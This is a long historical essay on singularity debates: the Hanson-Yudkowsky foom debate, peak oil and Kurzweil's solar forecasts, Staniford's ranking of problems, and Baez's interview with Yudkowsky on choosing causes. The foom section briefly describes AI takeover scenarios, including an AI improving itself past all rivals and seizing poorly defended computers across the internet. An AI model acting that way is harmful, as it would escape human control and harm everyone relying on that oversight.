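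This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the mind already has settled goals and can predict what each change will do to them. People often have neither, and their values drift without any deliberate change. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, writing under the name Roko, made a related objection. He granted that a perfectly consistent maximiser would not knowingly change its goals, but said he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become perfectly consistent maximisers. Yudkowsky presented the Gandhi argument as a rough one and hoped to develop a formal theory of how a mind could safely modify the part of itself that does the modifying.

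### Apocalyptism and other leftovers

Yudkowsky also describes a fourth meaning, "apocalyptism", which he rejects. This is the vague belief that some crazy nerds expect something huge to happen and that their expectation is "geek religion". He blames it on people who have read a blog post about a newspaper article and learned none of the three arguments. The comparison with religion became a lasting criticism of the singularity, including among some people who knew the arguments well.

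He has a better reason for excluding the Extropians' definition, the moment when progress is fastest. It has no premises or conclusion, and nothing of interest follows from it. But the institute's own definition, the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, has the same problem, because it implies nothing about what to expect unless it is combined with one of the three arguments.

Authors do not fit into the schools as neatly as the table suggests. In the comments on *FAI FAQ draft*, a later summary that used the same scheme, one reader pointed out that Vinge's 1993 paper doesn't mention black holes or event horizons. The black hole comparison comes from his Omni article ten years earlier. The 1993 paper also draws on all three schools. It opens with the acceleration of technological progress, then turns to superhuman minds and what they would create. Yudkowsky is right that Vinge gave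 the modern term its original meaning, but Vinge did not hold the strong claim consistently.

Another commenter noted that many views are hybrids. Kurzweil, for example, gives AI a major role and also writes about the limits of prediction. The scheme allows for this because it separates claims, and one person may hold several.

Some views fit none of the three schools. A third commenter argued that people have not designed computers on their own for decades. Engineers and machines already improve computers together, and the human share of the work shrinks a little with each round of automation. This process is a feedback loop, but it includes no moment when a machine reaches human level and suddenly starts improving much faster. It could produce the same outcome as Good's argument, but more slowly, leaving more time to correct mistakes. The mathematical physicist John Baez later suggested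 a fourth school for a different reason. On LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, people who discuss the singularity mostly mean the intelligence explosion.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, by then an economist at George Mason University, debated how much of the world would take part in an intelligence explosion. They wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias, and MIRI later collected their posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else combined. In a review of the book, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2013) describes this scenario as taking perhaps weeks or even hours. Hanson also expected very fast growth eventually, but thought many competitors across the economy would share in it.

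Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks investors for money. It claims to have found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when it can take over most industries. Most investors would want extraordinary evidence before they believed this. Hanson asked why anyone should find a similar claim about a small team with an AI easier to believe.

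Hanson then offered a real example, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before almost anyone else had them. The team had understood the most powerful invention of the century early and was deliberately trying to improve its own ability to improve, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson didn't think a few more key insights would have saved it, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

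This is a strong argument against the idea that a feedback loop is enough. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was hardly closed. He called the missing factor "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. A mouse speeds up some of an engineer's work, but the engineer still thinks with the same brain. If tools help with only a fifth of the work, then even tools that did that fifth instantly would make the whole job only 25% faster. An AI that can redesign itself improves the part that does the thinking, and therefore its ability to make the next improvement.

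Yudkowsky's preferred precedent was the human brain, which let our ancestors dominate the planet and which other apes had no way to copy. Hanson agreed that some innovations had produced a single winner. The ancestor of all present life, for example, seems to have left no trace of any rivals. But farming and industry spread far more widely, which he attributed mainly to information leaking between groups. Companies also buy parts from each other and follow shared standards, so a leader's success benefits its suppliers, and others can imitate its methods more easily. Yudkowsky thought farming was too small an innovation for a fair comparison.

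Much of the disagreement is about whether the leading project would advance faster than its rivals could copy it. If abilities double every year, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival is about 1.4 times as capable, and the rival can still compete. If they double every week, the same lead amounts to 26 doublings, a factor of 67 million. But if rivals can copy each advance within a week, the lead shrinks to a factor of two even at that speed. Yudkowsky added that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs, which would make catching up even harder.

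The two men also worried about different things. Hanson suggested that people who fear a single dominant winner should encourage whatever spreads success, such as shared standards and agreements to share profits. Yudkowsky objected to equating dominance with unfriendliness. He argued that a mind far more powerful than all others could still be Friendly if its goals led it to leave people alone or help them, and that many equally powerful minds could all have bad goals.

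Others later took Hanson's side. In 2013, an economist at Econlib agreed that any superintelligence would come gradually and from many places. The economist also doubted that one would come at all, partly because people learn more about the world by observing it than by imagining it. In *3rd discussion*, notes from a later exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that Yudkowsky relied on one powerful abstraction without allowing for how messy it becomes when applied to the real world. Ngo thought this led Yudkowsky to expect sudden jumps and too little of the intermediate period in which people could learn and prepare.

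AI has so far developed more as Hanson expected in one important respect. Several companies have built comparable systems by combining many insights and borrowing freely from each other's published work. This is only weak evidence about a takeoff, because people did the research for most of this period, and Yudkowsky's argument concerns what happens when machines do it. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that neural networks became general earlier and faster than he had argued to Hanson. According to AISafety.info, he now thinks that ordinary improvements by human engineers may produce large enough leaps in ability to make AI dangerous before it begins to improve itself.

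## Peak oil and climate change as competing forecasts, 2005 to 2010

While Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating how fast machines might improve themselves, other writers expected technology to go backwards for lack of fuel. They based this on peak oil, when world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to fall for geological reasons. Kurzweil thought solar power would solve the energy problem before it became serious. The forecasts of machine improvement and technological decline covered the same few decades, and global warming was another reason to expect trouble in that period.

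### Hubbert's curve

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at the oil company Shell, worked out the basic idea in 1956. Geologists since then have drawn the history of an oil supply as a bell curve, as Jaccard (2020) explains in *Peak Oil Will Get Us First Anyway*. The usual formula is the S-curve that Modis used against Kurzweil, applied to the total amount of oil extracted. If Q is the oil pumped so far and U is all the oil that people will ever pump, the rate of production is

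dQ/dt = rQ(1 − Q/U)

where r is a constant. While Q is small, production grows almost exponentially at the rate r. It peaks when Q reaches half of U. So at the peak as much oil remains as people have already used, but they can't get it out of the ground any faster.

The estimate of U has little effect on the date of the peak. If production starts out growing at 7% a year, doubling U delays the peak by only about ten years. Kurzweil made a similar argument about errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power. Hubbert thought the United States would produce 150 to 200 billion barrels in all, which put the American peak between about 1965 and 1970. The peak came in 1970, which established his reputation.

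His forecast for the world was much less accurate. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and expected production to peak around 2000, at about 34 million barrels a day. Actual production in 2000 was about 75 million barrels a day and still rising.

Richard Heinberg, one of the best-known writers on peak oil, wrote in *The View from Oil's Peak* (2007) that experts agreed world oil production would peak but disagreed about when. He reasoned that the world peak is the sum of the peaks in individual fields and countries, which is true of any fixed set of fields. But U, the total amount of recoverable oil, depends on prices and technology, because a higher price makes expensive oil worth extracting and new methods reach previously inaccessible oil. The curve gives a reliable date only if prices and technology change little.

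For a few years the peak seemed to have arrived. Oil cost about $25 a barrel in 2002 and, according to The Market Oracle's *The Long Descent* (2014), briefly reached $147 in 2008. A rise like that should bring much more oil to market, but production had hardly grown since 2005. People who believed in an imminent peak took the flat output as confirmation, though fast-growing demand from China and years of low investment could also explain why prices rose so much while output stayed flat. Once the financial crisis hit, the price fell below $40 within months. *Peak Oil* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2015) describes an intense American movement of "peakists" preparing for what would follow the peak.

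### Greer, Kunstler and the end of the machine age

The American writer James Howard Kunstler argued in *The Long Emergency* (2005) that suburbs, cars and industrial farming all depended on cheap oil, and that nothing could replace it in time. According to a review in Shelf Awareness, he attacked Kurzweil by name in a sequel, *Too Much Magic* (2012), and blamed "techno grandiosity" for fantasies of a technological rescue. John Michael Greer, who then led a druid order and wrote a blog called The Archdruid Report, expected a slower decline, lasting generations.

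Peak oil writers doubted that change would keep accelerating. If cheap fuel drove the acceleration, it would end when fuel became scarce, possibly before anyone built a machine as intelligent as a person. Kurzweil did not expect human-level AI until the late 2020s, and fuel shortages seemed about to begin, so it seemed to kmoptimal that oil depletion "scuttled any hope for the Singularity" (*I've Started Saying "The Singularity" Without Irony*). Kurzweil's graph of computing could not show whether the acceleration would survive a fuel shortage, because almost all of its data came from a century in which the energy supply was growing. However, computers kept getting cheaper through the oil shocks of the 1970s.

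A blogger at Resource Insights (2008) complained instead that faith in technology turns people into "citizen-couch potatoes", who leave everything to the technologists and wait for miracles. This may be a good reason to dislike belief in the singularity, but it isn't evidence about whether one will happen.

Greer's most specific argument, made in April 2010, was about labour. He wrote that for three centuries economic development had meant replacing workers with machines. Once energy and materials ran short but people did not, he argued, it would make no sense to spend scarce resources on machines for jobs that people could do equally well. He expected Rosie the Riveter, the American factory worker of wartime posters, to win an imagined competition with an assembly-line robot.

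Stuart Staniford, a computer scientist who had spent a decade in technology start-ups, answered with arithmetic in *Robots vs Relocalists* (2010). He imagined two societies with equal amounts of land and sunlight and no fossil fuels. In Relocalista, vegetarian farmers do everything by hand. Singularitaria has no people, only intelligent machines that run on solar panels.

- Crops turn about 1% of sunlight into food, and human muscles turn about 20% of food energy into work. Multiplying these gives 0.2%.
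- Solar panels turn about 10% of sunlight into electricity, the grid delivers 93.5% of that, and motors turn 85% of what arrives into work. This gives about 8%, or 7% for robots that rely on batteries.

The machines therefore have about 40 times as much energy to work with. Several readers objected that Staniford had left out the energy needed to make and repair them, whereas people reproduce themselves. He agreed that he still had to work this out, but noted that raising children and supporting the elderly also takes a lot of energy. Even if the machines used nine-tenths of their energy on upkeep, they would still have about four times as much left as the farmers have before subtracting the farmers' own upkeep.

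Another reader gave the smaller example of someone with no electricity supply, who could probably balance a chequebook with less effort by cranking a generator to run a computer than by doing the sums by hand.

The calculation is a good answer to the claim that scarce energy favours human muscle. It doesn't show that our society could get from oil to solar-powered machines without breaking down, which was the more serious worry. It also assumes that someone has already solved the problem of AI.

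### Kurzweil's solar forecast

Kurzweil thought the transition would be quick. In February 2008 he presented the conclusions of an expert panel on engineering challenges, for which he had worked on solar energy with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. According to Live Science's *Solar Power to Rule in 20 Years, Futurists Say*, he reasoned that the Earth receives 10,000 times as much sunlight as people need for energy, and that the use of solar power was doubling every two years. Ten doublings over 20 years would increase it about 1,000 times, enough to meet all the world's energy needs. He also expected solar power to compete with fossil fuels on cost within about five years.

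Kurzweil extended the argument to the climate in *Expect exponential progress*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor that April. He argued that faster computing would "unlock a solution to global warming" because engineers would use it to design panels and fuel cells from nanoscale materials. He expected both to follow the law of accelerating returns because he classed them as information technologies.

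This argument has a gap, because it uses a law he had stated for computers, about how much a dollar buys, to forecast how much solar equipment people will install. Lower prices encourage installation, but panels still need land, power lines and a way to store energy for the night. Cars, ships and steelworks that burn fuel also have to be replaced or rebuilt before they can use solar electricity, and many last for decades.

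An economist at Econlib (2008) objected that the two-year doubling didn't follow from any account of the technology. The doublings would stop unless someone found a cheap solution that worked at large scale, and in that case they should come faster, so an average of exactly two years for two decades would be lucky.

Kurzweil and the peak oil writers used much the same method, extending a regular curve that a quantity had followed in the past. The peak oil writers followed one S-curve to its top and assumed that nothing would replace oil in time, while Kurzweil assumed that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. The data on oil or solar panels alone could not show which assumption was correct. Hubbert had been closer to Kurzweil on this point. In his 1956 paper, *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, he expected nuclear power to take over from oil.

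### Staniford's order of problems

A month after his reply to Greer, Staniford ranked four problems in the essay *Singularity > Climate Change > Peak Oil > Financial Crisis* (2010), which the website Resilience also published. He used ">" to mean that the problem on the left will have its main impact later than the one on the right and is a more serious threat to humanity.

Staniford put the financial crisis last because debt isn't a physical quantity. People had made more promises than they could keep and would have to renegotiate them, which would be painful but had happened many times before. Peak oil would be a physical limit with no precedent, and adapting to it would mean rebuilding transport over several decades. He thought it would also come later. He had begun to doubt the case for a very near peak, partly because Iraq was expanding production, and he expected output to pass its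 2008 high.

Staniford ranked climate change above peak oil because people would notice an oil shortage sooner. When oil is short, the price rises at once and keeps rising until people use less. He thought rich societies wasted so much that they could manage by becoming a few percent more efficient each year, as they had after the shocks of the 1970s. To him, the real dangers of peak oil were wars over resources and turning food into fuel. People burning fuel get no such immediate signal about warming. The gases build up, the climate and the economy both take decades to respond, and by the time everyone agrees that the problem is urgent, a great deal of damage is unavoidable. Staniford found it almost inconceivable that oil would peak later than about 2030, and expected the worst of the warming after 2050.

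The last step, putting the singularity above climate change, is the most unusual. Wind, solar and nuclear power already existed, and inventing better versions is the kind of task Western societies enjoy and reward. Automation, by contrast, was gradually putting people out of work, and further innovation would only speed this up.

Staniford agreed with much of Kurzweil's argument. He accepted that innovation had sped up over human history, though he noted that the world economy had grown by a few percent a year throughout the industrial era, with no dramatic acceleration recently. He saw no reason to doubt Moore's law, and thought it plausible that computers would match the raw processing power of all human brains in about 25 years. He also accepted that nobody could predict what the world would be like after machines became as intelligent as people.

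He disagreed with Kurzweil about software and about who would benefit. He thought reproducing human reasoning would take conceptual breakthroughs, which nobody can schedule. Kurzweil expected people to keep up with machines by merging with them, but new medical technologies need long clinical trials and new chips do not, so machines would improve much faster than people. He had felt "incredibly depressed" for a few weeks after reading *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kurzweil had meant as good news.

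His own fear was about the labour market. Companies adopt a technology because it is profitable, whatever its effect on human welfare. A machine as good as a worker can work day and night, has no rights and is easy to copy, so he expected a singularity to show up in the statistics as an employment rate of zero. To estimate when this would happen, he plotted the share of American men aged 25 to 54 who had jobs and extended the trend to 2100.

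The result did not support Kurzweil's date. The share had fallen from about 94% in the mid-1950s to about 81% in early 2010, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year. At that rate it would still be about 60% in 2100 and would not reach zero for more than three centuries. Staniford doubted that the decline would speed up enough to fit a singularity in 2045, but he also doubted that it would stay linear, because decades of faster computers should have some large effect. His best guess was that a singularity of some kind was coming, but more slowly than Kurzweil thought. Just as a black hole's gravity tears a falling body apart before it reaches the centre, he expected automation to strain society long before a singularity arrived.

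He also thought that solving one problem might worsen another. A security guard with a job drives to work and may fly on holiday. The robot that replaces him uses a little electricity and no oil, so expensive oil would not necessarily slow automation, as Greer and Kunstler assumed it would.

The danger in this essay differs from the scenarios of the three schools that Yudkowsky had distinguished. It requires only that machines be as good as people and cheaper, not that they improve themselves or become superintelligent. They also don't need to have bad goals, which were the Singularity Institute's main concern.

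The argument for putting this danger first is weaker than the argument for putting climate change above oil. If people can renegotiate debts because debts are only promises, they can also change who receives the income from machines. Staniford answered in the discussion of his April post that people need to feel useful, and that communities living largely on welfare tend to become dysfunctional. He may be right, but present-day communities of that kind are poor as well as out of work, and the pattern may not hold for a society in which hardly anybody needs a job.

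### What happened to oil

Staniford was right that world oil output would pass its 2008 high. The world produced about 85 million barrels a day in 2005. International Energy Agency (IEA) figures, reported in Chinese by Cui (2026) for the news agency Xinhua, imply that it produced about 106 million a day in 2025, a quarter more.

Most of the early growth came from shale, a source that peak oil writers had dismissed. American companies learned to extract its oil by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock. US crude production had fallen from 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 to 5 million in 2008, much as Hubbert's curve predicted. The US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) reports 13.7 million for 2025. Hubbert's most famous forecast held for almost half a century and then failed because the amount of recoverable oil had changed.

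In *Oil, war and the fate of industrial societies*, a 2022 essay that Resilience republished in October 2026, Heinberg conceded that the most pessimistic dates for peak oil were wrong. But he described the shale boom as short-lived and said that no second one was coming. US production has since grown by about 15%.

Greer defends the forecast by narrowing it. On his current blog, Ecosophia, he writes that "peak oil" meant the peak in conventional production, which he dates to 2005. Conventional output did stop growing at about that time, but the predicted crisis depended on how much fuel people could buy, and a car runs equally well on petrol from shale. In 2026 Greer called the overview of the future he had written twenty years earlier his ["earliest and least accurate"]. Industrial countries have not replaced machines with manual labour. According to the IEA, data centres accounted for half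 of the growth in US electricity use in 2025.

World oil production did fall sharply in 2026, but the cause was the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which cut exports from the Gulf. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reports that production between March and September averaged 8 million barrels a day below the previous year's level. By October it had recovered to 105.4 million barrels a day, and the IEA expects a record 108.1 million in 2027.

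The shock was a fair test of Staniford's claim about prices. People noticed the problem immediately and used less, as he had predicted. The EIA expects Brent crude, the main international benchmark, to average $96 a barrel in 2026, up from $69 in 2025. Consumption was down by 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter, though part of the drop came from physical shortages of refined fuels.

Oil production may still peak soon, but because of falling demand rather than the limits on supply that Hubbert's followers had in mind. In a supply peak, the wells can't deliver more, so the price rises. When demand peaks instead, because people switch to electric cars and other substitutes, the price tends to fall and producers leave oil in the ground. Production follows much the same curve in both cases, so a bell curve alone can't distinguish them. The IEA found that growth in demand slowed slightly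 in 2025, to 0.7%. The Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes a yearly survey of world energy, counted differently and found growth rising to 1.3%, as DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports. Neither kind of peak had arrived by 2025, so Staniford's limit of about 2030 could still prove right or wrong.

### Solar power, warming and jobs

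Kurzweil's predicted growth rate for solar power was nearly right. Solar panels generated about 12 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2008 and 10.12 exajoules, or about 2,800 terawatt-hours, in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. Output grew more than 230-fold in 17 years, doubling every 26 months on average. The Econlib economist had thought such sustained growth would take a lot of luck.

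Yet solar power supplied only 1.7% of the world's energy in 2025, and fossil fuels supplied 86%. The forecast's main mistake was its starting point. A thousandfold increase reaches 100% only from a base of 0.1%, and solar electricity supplied about 0.01% in 2008. Even if it had doubled on schedule, it would have reached only about 7% of today's energy use by 2028.

The error persisted in 2016, when Kurzweil still expected solar power to dominate within about 12 years and Fortune (2016) gave its share of world energy as around 2%. The Energy Institute's figure for 2025 is lower, at 1.7%. Fortune's number was closer to solar's share of electricity, which is only part of the energy people use. Solar supplied almost 9% of electricity in 2025. If its share of all energy doubled every two years from 1.7%, it would reach 100% in about 2037. At the 30% growth that Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical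 Review of World Energy* (2026) reports for 2025, it would take until about 2041, and growth usually slows long before a technology has the whole market.

Solar power did become cheap, but a few years later than he expected and through mass production of silicon panels rather than nanotechnology. So far it has mostly added to fossil fuels rather than replacing them. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) shows that wind and solar together contributed more new energy in 2025 than any single fossil fuel, but coal, oil and gas also all reached record highs, according to Dalrymple (2026).

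Those records fit Staniford's view that warming gives people too weak a signal to act on. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024, the hottest year on record, at about 1.55°C above the 1850 to 1900 average, and 2025 at about 1.4°C. In 2010 the figure was about 1°C. Staniford did not forecast temperatures, and nobody can yet check his expectation that the worst will come after 2050.

The order in which Staniford expected his top two problems, climate change and automation, to arrive now looks doubtful, because current forecasts put AI that matches the best human researchers well before the date he gave for the worst of the warming. He admitted to a reader in 2010 that he had forced this part of the ranking a little to make it neat, and said that both problems would probably get steadily worse over the century. His ranking of the two by seriousness does not depend on which comes first.

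Employment has so far risen, contrary to his trend. He drew his graph near the bottom of a recession, and by 2025 the share of American men aged 25 to 54 with jobs had recovered to about 86%. This is still well below its 1950s level, so the long decline was real, but it did not continue over the next 15 years even though software improved. His forecast of zero employment assumed machines that can do everything a worker can, and no such machines were on sale in 2025.

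## Which problem to work on: Baez and Yudkowsky, 2010 to 2011

Staniford ranked dangers by how serious they were and when they would arrive. Anyone deciding which danger to work on also needs to know how many people are already working on it and what one more person could add. The mathematical physicist John Baez discussed this with Yudkowsky in autumn 2010. Baez had a practical reason to ask, because he had just decided to leave his own field.

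Baez taught at the University of California, Riverside, and was an expert in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects through their relationships. He told Physics Forums that he wrote 300 issues of an online column about mathematical physics and quit in 2010 "when I started taking climate change seriously". In January of that year, he posted a map of deforestation in Borneo in *Diary* (Baez, 2010), along with a warning that the Himalayan glaciers could be gone in 25 years. (They are shrinking, but glaciologists expect much of the ice to last for decades beyond 2035.) In July, in *Azimuth* (2010), he announced a new blog and promised interviews with scientists "seriously engaged with the future".

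His interview with Yudkowsky appeared in three parts in 2011. Baez introduced it with Yudkowsky's three schools and added a fourth, people who expect no singularity, which he thought was more popular than any of the others. Baez wrote that most of these people had never thought seriously about the matter, though a few had worked out objections. He also mentioned people who want to prevent a singularity because they think it is possible but undesirable and avoidable. The institute has since moved towards prevention.

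Baez liked that singularitarians care about the future and expect it to be very different from the present. But he was distressed that people with different visions of the future do most of their serious thinking among those who agree with them. He had in mind environmentalists and singularitarians, as well as people who worry about global warming and people who don't. Each group ends up more confident in its assumptions than an outsider would find reasonable, and can easily see the errors of every group but its own.

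### Scope, marginal impact and comparative advantage

In the third part, *This Week's Finds (Week 313)*, Baez (2011) said he believed that a mass extinction was under way and that its effects would be painfully evident by the end of the century. He thought he couldn't do much about it, but disasters vary in size, and if some species were going to survive and others were not, even small actions now might make a difference. He asked whether he should work on that or on something else.

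Yudkowsky answered that people choosing between good causes must correct for a flaw in their intuitions. In one experiment, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds.

| Birds saved | Average answer |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

People offered only 10% more on average to save a hundred times as many birds. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. One explanation is that people picture a single bird with oil on its wings, and how strongly they feel about it determines how much they offer. Another is that they pay for the satisfaction of having helped, and stop when they have enough of it. Yudkowsky cited two similar results. Residents of four American states would pay only 22% more to protect all 57 of the states' wilderness areas than to protect one, and people offered more to save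 one child than to save eight.

Household budgets explain part of the result, since few families could pay $8,000 for 200,000 birds even if they valued each bird equally. But budgets don't explain why the answers barely changed. The experiments are good evidence that feelings are a poor measure of a problem's size, though they don't provide a better one, particularly for a danger that has never occurred.

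Yudkowsky proposed to compare causes by multiplying three things:

- Scope is how much is at stake.
- Marginal impact is how much one more person or dollar would change, given what others are already doing.
- Comparative advantage is how well the work suits the particular person.

Yudkowsky compared the stakes using two pairs of possible futures. In the first pair, intelligent life thrives in both futures, but 95% of today's non-primate species survive in one and 80% in the other. In the second pair, intelligent life either thrives or dies out. Because civilisation might last for billions of years and spread between galaxies, he thought the second difference was so much larger that even a tiny chance of affecting it outweighed a large chance of affecting the first. He considered a future run by an AI with the wrong goals roughly as great a loss as extinction.

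Yudkowsky argued that an additional person or dollar would make less difference in environmentalism than in AI safety, because millions of people already worked on environmental problems and practically no one worked on making AI safe. Saving species was already a prestigious cause that attracted researchers and money. The Singularity Institute received about $432,000 in gifts in 2009. Yudkowsky said he might send the next dollar to environmentalism if ten people were working on it and millions on Friendly AI.

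Yudkowsky explained comparative advantage with the example of a lawyer who spends an hour serving in a soup kitchen. The lawyer would usually help more by working an extra hour and donating the pay. Yudkowsky's advice on where Baez should go in life was "not environmentalism". He did not tell Baez to work on AI, which he thought most people couldn't do effectively. He said Baez could choose another existential risk, help to spread rationality and awareness of such risks, or earn money and give it away.

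A careful person's marginal impact also depends on who would do the work instead. Earlier in the interview, Baez worried that cautious people avoid dangerous research and leave it to those who underestimate the danger. His example was geoengineering, the use of large engineering projects to counteract global warming. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem in AI. He wanted reckless projects to look stupid, because calling them dangerous would only make them more attractive to people who wanted to feel important.

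### Would AI come too late?

Baez had also objected that environmental damage might come before the technology to repair it. He could imagine an optimist telling him that nanotechnology would soon remove carbon dioxide from the air and that people would bring back lost species from their DNA. If AI was going to arrive too late to help with this century's problems, perhaps he should work on them directly.

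Yudkowsky replied that he had no idea when AI would arrive, though he would be "genuinely and deeply shocked" if it took another century without a collapse of civilisation. He said the way he divided his effort between earlier and later arrivals probably implied a median date of around 2030. But he did not think the date should change his decision or Baez's, because somebody would have to solve the problem of Friendly AI eventually, it affected everything else, and hardly anyone was trying.

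Baez answered "Ably argued!" and left any further reply for later. The two men were partly discussing different questions. Baez wanted to know whether AI would arrive in time to repair environmental damage, so the date was crucial to him, since a machine built in 2080 can't stop a forest from disappearing in 2040. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with the danger of AI, which people will still have to face if AI arrives late.

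The date matters somewhat even for Yudkowsky's question. If AI is a century away, people working on its safety in 80 years will know much more about what the machines are like, and humanity has to survive until then. A critic on LessWrong had argued in 2010 that if human-level AI was far off, people would have to deal with other existential risks without its help. The critic accepted that AI should come first if Yudkowsky was right to expect superintelligence in one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end, but could find no detailed argument for that forecast.

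Yudkowsky's median forecast of about 2030 is now well within the range of expert forecasts, so Baez's worry that AI would arrive too late to matter has become much weaker. This doesn't show that Yudkowsky had good grounds in 2010 for the date, which he offered reluctantly and without any supporting calculation.

### Tiny probabilities and vast futures

Comparing species with intelligent life requires multiplying a very large value by a possibly very small probability. If a thriving future is worth a billion times as much as saving the extra 15% of species, then increasing the chance of that future by one in a hundred million is worth ten times as much as certainly saving the species. Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, and the billion is little more than a guess.

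The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar calculation. He argued that the future could be so long that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying humanity's expansion into space by more than ten million years. A LessWrong reader applied this to a disaster that sets civilisation back 10,000 years before it recovers. Making the disaster ten percentage points less likely saves 1,000 years on average. On Bostrom's figures, that is worth the same as cutting the risk of permanent ruin by one in a million.

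The tiny probability is the chance that one extra person's work makes the difference. Yudkowsky did not think the danger from AI was itself improbable. A single voter also has a tiny chance of deciding an election, and people don't usually consider that a good reason to ignore elections. Still, it is very important to know whether the work helps or harms, because the larger the stakes, the worse it is to be wrong about this. By his own later account, Yudkowsky had got it wrong in 2000, when he was in a hurry to build superintelligence.

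Baez defended a more cautious approach in a later discussion on LessWrong. He wrote that one person could choose a tiny chance of doing enormous good, and another a high chance of doing a little good, such as teaching mathematics to university students, without either being irrational. Others objected that, by a theorem of von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, anyone who chooses consistently behaves as if maximising the average value of some quantity, called utility. Baez answered that the theorem assumes a person can list and rank the options, which someone changing careers can rarely do.

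Baez's critics were right that unknown options are no reason to choose badly between the known ones. But the theorem supports Yudkowsky's position less than they suggested, because it requires only that people's preferences be consistent, not that they value a galactic civilisation by any particular amount. Someone who thinks such a civilisation is worth only a thousand times as much as the threatened species can maximise utility and still work on saving the species. One reader asked a persistent advocate of the large-stakes argument to estimate how valuable a good singularity was, how likely it was, and how much more likely it would become if he gave away a tenth of his wealth. Without an estimate of that last quantity, the size of the stakes can't settle where to give.

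### Neglect and tractability

Few people worked on AI safety, which could mean either that there were easy discoveries to make or that nobody knew how to make any. If every doubling of the number of researchers brings the same amount of progress, someone who joins ten researchers contributes nearly ten thousand times as much as someone who joins a hundred thousand. But on some problems, the first ten people may achieve nothing because they lack a theory, a machine to experiment on, or any way to tell whether they are right.

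The 2010 critic thought the institute should have compared AI numerically with other existential risks but hadn't. The critic argued that all such risks got little attention, so AI's neglect did not make it special. Another reader replied that most other existential risks attract money because they have smaller versions. Governments prepare for engineered diseases because an outbreak could kill many thousands without killing everyone, and these preparations may also help against something worse. By 2010 there had been no small AI disasters to prompt similar spending. This is a good reason to expect that AI risk would stay neglected, but it doesn't show that work on it would succeed.

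The same issue came up in *against "AI risk"*, a 2012 discussion on LessWrong that began with a complaint about the institute's focus on AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with the institute, replied that he had studied nuclear winter, biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids and supervolcanoes and had found nothing comparably large and neglected. By his account, Bill Gates thought AI was more likely than biology to end humanity but preferred to work on biology, partly because it was more tractable.

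Another participant recalled the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and asked whether people with little knowledge of physics could have done anything useful about it ten years in advance. The weapon scientists calculated the risk themselves. The comparison is encouraging only if the people who build a dangerous machine are able and willing to check it, and Yudkowsky doubted that AI developers would be.

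Yudkowsky warned that an unsolved problem always looks hard because nobody can see the solution, even though one insight might make it easy. He hoped to finish his theory of safe self-modification, build the AI and "Win", but the institute never completed the theory. The problem was neglected, as he said, but less tractable than he hoped, at least with the approach he chose.

The crowding argument also depends on how broadly someone defines a field. Millions of people may work on the environment, but almost nobody was working on new mathematics for understanding the biosphere, so a mathematician who entered the field could still be the first to try a particular idea.

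### How climate damage could raise other risks

Yudkowsky treated the loss of species and the loss of intelligent life as separate outcomes. In *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, a LessWrong discussion of the interview, a reader who liked his answer objected that ordinary events also affect the chance of extinction. The reader thought even American involvement in Libya must slightly raise or lower that chance, but couldn't say which. Warming could matter more, because it might cause crop failures and migration, make wars between nuclear powers more likely, or leave governments too distracted to cooperate on dangerous technologies.

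Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument. He accepted that a short-term problem might affect existential risk, but expected the effect to be so weak that it should be heavily discounted. He suspected that people who made the argument had really chosen their cause because it was conventional or felt good.

A large discount is not enough to dismiss the objection. If the long-term future is worth a billion times as much as the species, then 1% of it is still worth ten million times as much. On Yudkowsky's own reasoning, the best case for climate work would be its effect on the long-term future, and the extra species would hardly matter. The choice then depends on whether one more person would reduce existential risk more by working on AI or on the climate. Crowding is his better argument, because the size of the stakes no longer distinguishes the two problems.

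He also argued that the collapse of civilisation would not by itself put the whole future at stake. Another civilisation would rise a century or two later, so the loss would be permanent only if ours had a better-than-average chance of building a good future. Shulman also expected survivors to recover lost technology, since they could take metals from ruined cities and get energy from wood, crops and water power.

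Others in the 2012 discussion were less confident. People have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. Water power works only in some places, and plant material generally holds less energy than coal or oil. A society knocked back to the technology of 1600 might therefore be unable to repeat the industrial revolution, though this has never been tested. If warming could cause such a complete collapse, a moderate chance that recovery fails would make severe climate damage an existential risk in its own right.

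### What Baez did next

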